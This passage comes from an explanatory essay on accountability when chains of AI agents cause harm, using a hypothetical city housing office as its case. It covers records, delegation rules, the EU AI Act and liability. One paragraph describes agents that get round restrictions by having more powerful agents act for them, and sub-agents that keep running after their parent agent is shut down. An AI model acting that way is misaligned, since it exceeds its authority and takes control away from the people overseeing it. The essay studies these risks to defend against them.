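| Agent that called the tool | Sub-agent |
| Tool | Mailing service |
| Authority for the action | Contact tenants in the northern district |
| Checks made, with results | Supervisor's approval: given |

The last field is especially useful when people check work in pieces. It would show the city that a supervisor approved the letters and that nobody checked how long tenants would have to reply. An investigator would still have to think to look for the missing check.

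Besanson also warns of "attribution dilution", in which every action in a long chain may be traceable to some agent but hard to connect to the original request. This can happen if a coordinating agent condenses its sub-agents' records into a line such as "the reminders went out". SARC instead keeps the full records and arranges them in a tree that branches wherever the work was split.

### Passing on authority and accountability

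In SARC, an action may use only the authority shared by every person and agent in the chain. Suppose the caseworker may contact tenants in the northern district, the coordinating agent may contact any tenant, and the sub-agent may contact any tenant and also close files. For this request, the sub-agent may contact only tenants in the northern district and may not close files. If the people and agents in a chain have no authority in common, the work stops. Adding another agent to the chain can reduce the shared authority but never increase it.

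Without such a rule, an agent can get around a restriction by asking a more powerful agent to act for it. Reid and colleagues consider agents based on language models especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train the models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. They also describe sub-agents that keep working after someone has shut down the agent that started them. To prevent this, they propose passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every sub-agent a time limit.

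*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that accountability should pass back up a chain of delegation, even though authority shrinks at each step down. Suppose agent A gives a job to B, and B gives part of it to C. A often cannot watch C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement about it. A then checks B's own work and confirms that B checked C's. If a mistake by C causes A a loss, B must compensate A even though C was at fault, and B can then claim compensation from C.

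In a long chain of delegation, the person at the top cannot reasonably check agents many steps away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent's acceptance is worth little unless someone can pay. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents deposit money before starting a job, and that the customer have a fixed period to challenge the result. A fault discovered after that would damage the agent's reputation, but the agent would keep its deposit. Many tenants discover a lost benefit only when the rent is due, which could easily be after the challenge period has ended.

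Another of their rules could make emergent harm more likely. If a sub-task is hard to verify, they want the planner to keep splitting it until someone can verify every piece. In the housing-benefit renewal, the reviewers could already verify every piece, and splitting the work further would have made it even less likely that one of them would see both the deadline and the certificate. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an attacker can hide a harmful aim by dividing it into innocent-looking tasks, but they do not discuss how dividing work can also hide harm that nobody intends.

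They also want agents to question requests that break no rule but are unclear in context. This is more promising, because the technician who asked about the Hyatt's rods had not been told to look for danger either.

### What researchers have tested

Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of their rules. Besanson tested SARC in a simulation of a purchasing agent, with 50 runs of 1,000 randomly generated orders each. Orders above €50,000 needed approval. When the only safeguard was an audit afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders per run broke this rule. SARC let none through, but two simpler systems that checked orders beforehand also let none through.

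A program then confirmed that every action in SARC's records had a chain of people and agents attached. This is a weak test of attribution because it requires only that the chain is not empty, so a record that left out the coordinating agent could pass.

Nian and colleagues draw on tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools. It blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. It signed its records so that later changes could be detected, and it typically added about 8 milliseconds to each request, so good records need not slow agents down much. But Aegis reliably records only the agent that made the request and the session it belonged to, not the full chain of delegation above it, so in the housing office it would have left much the same gap as the database log.

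Another of their methods works when the logs are missing. It puts a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a separate test, with all agent names removed, it scored only 22 to 24 per cent at identifying agents, though other methods scored 4 per cent at most. Even a perfect score would not show who had asked for each passage.

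Nian and colleagues developed all of these tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a working system. The evidence shows that parts of a good record are feasible, but not that anyone can yet follow a request through a chain like the one in the housing office.

### When the record is complete and nobody made a mistake

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why people may be unable to say what caused a failure. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. Better records and tools can help with both. The third reason, which they call "diffuse causation", is that there is no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. We can then attribute the harm only to all the participants together.

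The late reminders could be a case of this. Suppose the city repairs its logs, and they show that the supervisor took two days to approve the letters, which the office's rules allow. The mailing service then held them for three days to fill a batch, as its terms permit, and the post took another three. Together these steps took eight of the ten days. Attribution completeness would now be 1, but no entry would record a mistake.

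By Thompson's standard, one could still blame the coordinating agent, or whoever put it in charge, for not allowing time for delays in approvals and post. But that is a judgement about planning, and the only evidence the log can provide for it is the dates.

Nian and colleagues suggest that when several participants produce an outcome together, auditors should reconstruct the network of who influenced whom instead of a single chain. For the late letters, that network would include the caseworker, both agents, the supervisor and the mailing service. The city would then have a full list of who or what might be to blame, but would still need a way to choose among them.

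To judge people's excuses, the city also needs to know what each of them could see, which logs of actions alone don't record. For example, it needs to know whether the mailing service's terms appeared on the supervisor's screen or in the coordinating agent's instructions.

Reid and colleagues, like Thompson, want organisations to assign accountability beforehand, because there may be no decisive step. They also recommend testing the assembled system by deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed responses, and checking whether the rest of the system still works. The city would have discovered the problem if it had delayed a test letter's approval by two days and followed the letter to a tenant's door.

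This kind of test is easiest when one organisation runs everything. The city can change its supervisor's rules, but it may not be able to inspect the mailing company's software or make the company send letters sooner.

### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The law can impose duties on organisations that do not control one another. The European Union's AI Act does this mainly according to their roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how these roles apply to agents. Most duties on the providers and users of AI systems apply only if the system is "high-risk", which depends partly on its intended use.

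| Role | In the housing office | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Company that trained the model | Give information to those who build on the model; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Company that built the agents | Manage risks, ensure accuracy and robustness, make human oversight possible, write instructions | Postponed |
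| Deployer of a high-risk system | The city | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, assess its effects on people's rights | Postponed |

In June 2026, the EU finalised a delay to the duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. These duties include Articles 14 and 26, which do not yet bind anyone in the housing office. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 covers the deployer's part in that oversight.

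The Act's duties for high-risk systems may never apply to the city's agent. An agent that only sends reminders may not count as high-risk, but one that decides who keeps a benefit probably would, since the Act's high-risk uses include access to essential services. If the city adapted a general office agent for such decisions, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to give the city technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product in this way.

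Even when Article 14 applies, Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between providers' and deployers' duties. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must appoint competent people and suspend the system if it notices certain serious risks, but in their reading it has no clear duty to carry out the measures the provider specified. For example, the agents' provider could recommend testing the whole process from request to reply, and the city might lawfully ignore the advice.

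Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act relies on providers to pass information along the chain, and that this does not solve the problem of many hands. The company that trained the model cannot foresee every set of tools and instructions that others will combine with it. The city knows its tenants but has much less technical knowledge. Even if each gives the other accurate information, neither may discover that the approval, batching and postal delays add up to eight days.

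The mailing service fits none of the three roles, unless its tool is itself an AI system. Article 25 of the Act still requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools built into it, covering the information and help the provider needs to comply. Such an agreement might have revealed the three-day delay. The requirement helps less if an agent chooses a tool while it is working, because the toolmaker may then have no agreement with anyone.

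The Act also addresses combined effects to a limited extent. A voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models calls for providers to test them as parts of larger systems and to consider failures of coordination with other AI systems. But the code deals with systemic risks, which will not include a harm such as tenants in one city losing a month's rent. The four systemic risks that every such provider must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

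### Making any one contributor pay the whole loss

Courts can compensate victims without settling exactly how much blame each contributor deserves. Under joint and several liability, a victim may recover the entire loss from any one of the parties liable for it. Whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose the tenants lose €120,000 in total. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the company that built the agents, 30 per cent to the city and 20 per cent to the mailing service, but the agent company is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the tenants receive €60,000. Under joint and several liability, they can recover all €120,000 from the city. The city gets €24,000 back from the mailing service and bears the other €96,000, although its own share was €36,000.

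The scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose would not protect the tenants in this way, because it bases liability on a chain of contracts and the tenants have no contract with anyone in the chain. If a company in the middle of the chain goes bankrupt, those above it may also be unable to recover their losses from those below.

Under joint and several liability, the city may have to pay for faults anywhere in the process, so it has reason to look at the whole process and to choose partners that carry insurance and keep good records. When each party owes only its share of a loss, dividing the work among many parties can make every share too small to justify a check. If a €10,000 check would prevent the €120,000 loss, a company with a 5 per cent share would avoid only €6,000 in liability by paying for it.

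This advantage depends on how hard it is to recover money from the others. If every party is solvent and recovery is cheap, each ends up paying its own share, and the company with 5 per cent still has no reason to pay for the check. The incentive is strongest for a wealthy organisation whose partners could not pay their shares.

Those partners may take less care, because victims will usually pursue the city instead. Wealthy organisations may also avoid joining the chain, even as reviewers, much as the antenna manufacturer refused to review the Texas builders' plan. A legislature could limit what a reviewer has to pay, so that checking someone's work does not make the reviewer liable for all the harm it causes.

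Joint and several liability also applies only to parties who are already liable. If the law requires negligence and everyone involved in the late letters acted reasonably, nobody is liable to the tenants. Strict liability, which does not require fault, can fill this gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets victims hold the makers of a product and of its defective components jointly and severally liable, including some toolmakers that have few duties under the AI Act. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a missed housing payment. Victims must also prove a defect, which is harder when every component worked as its maker intended.
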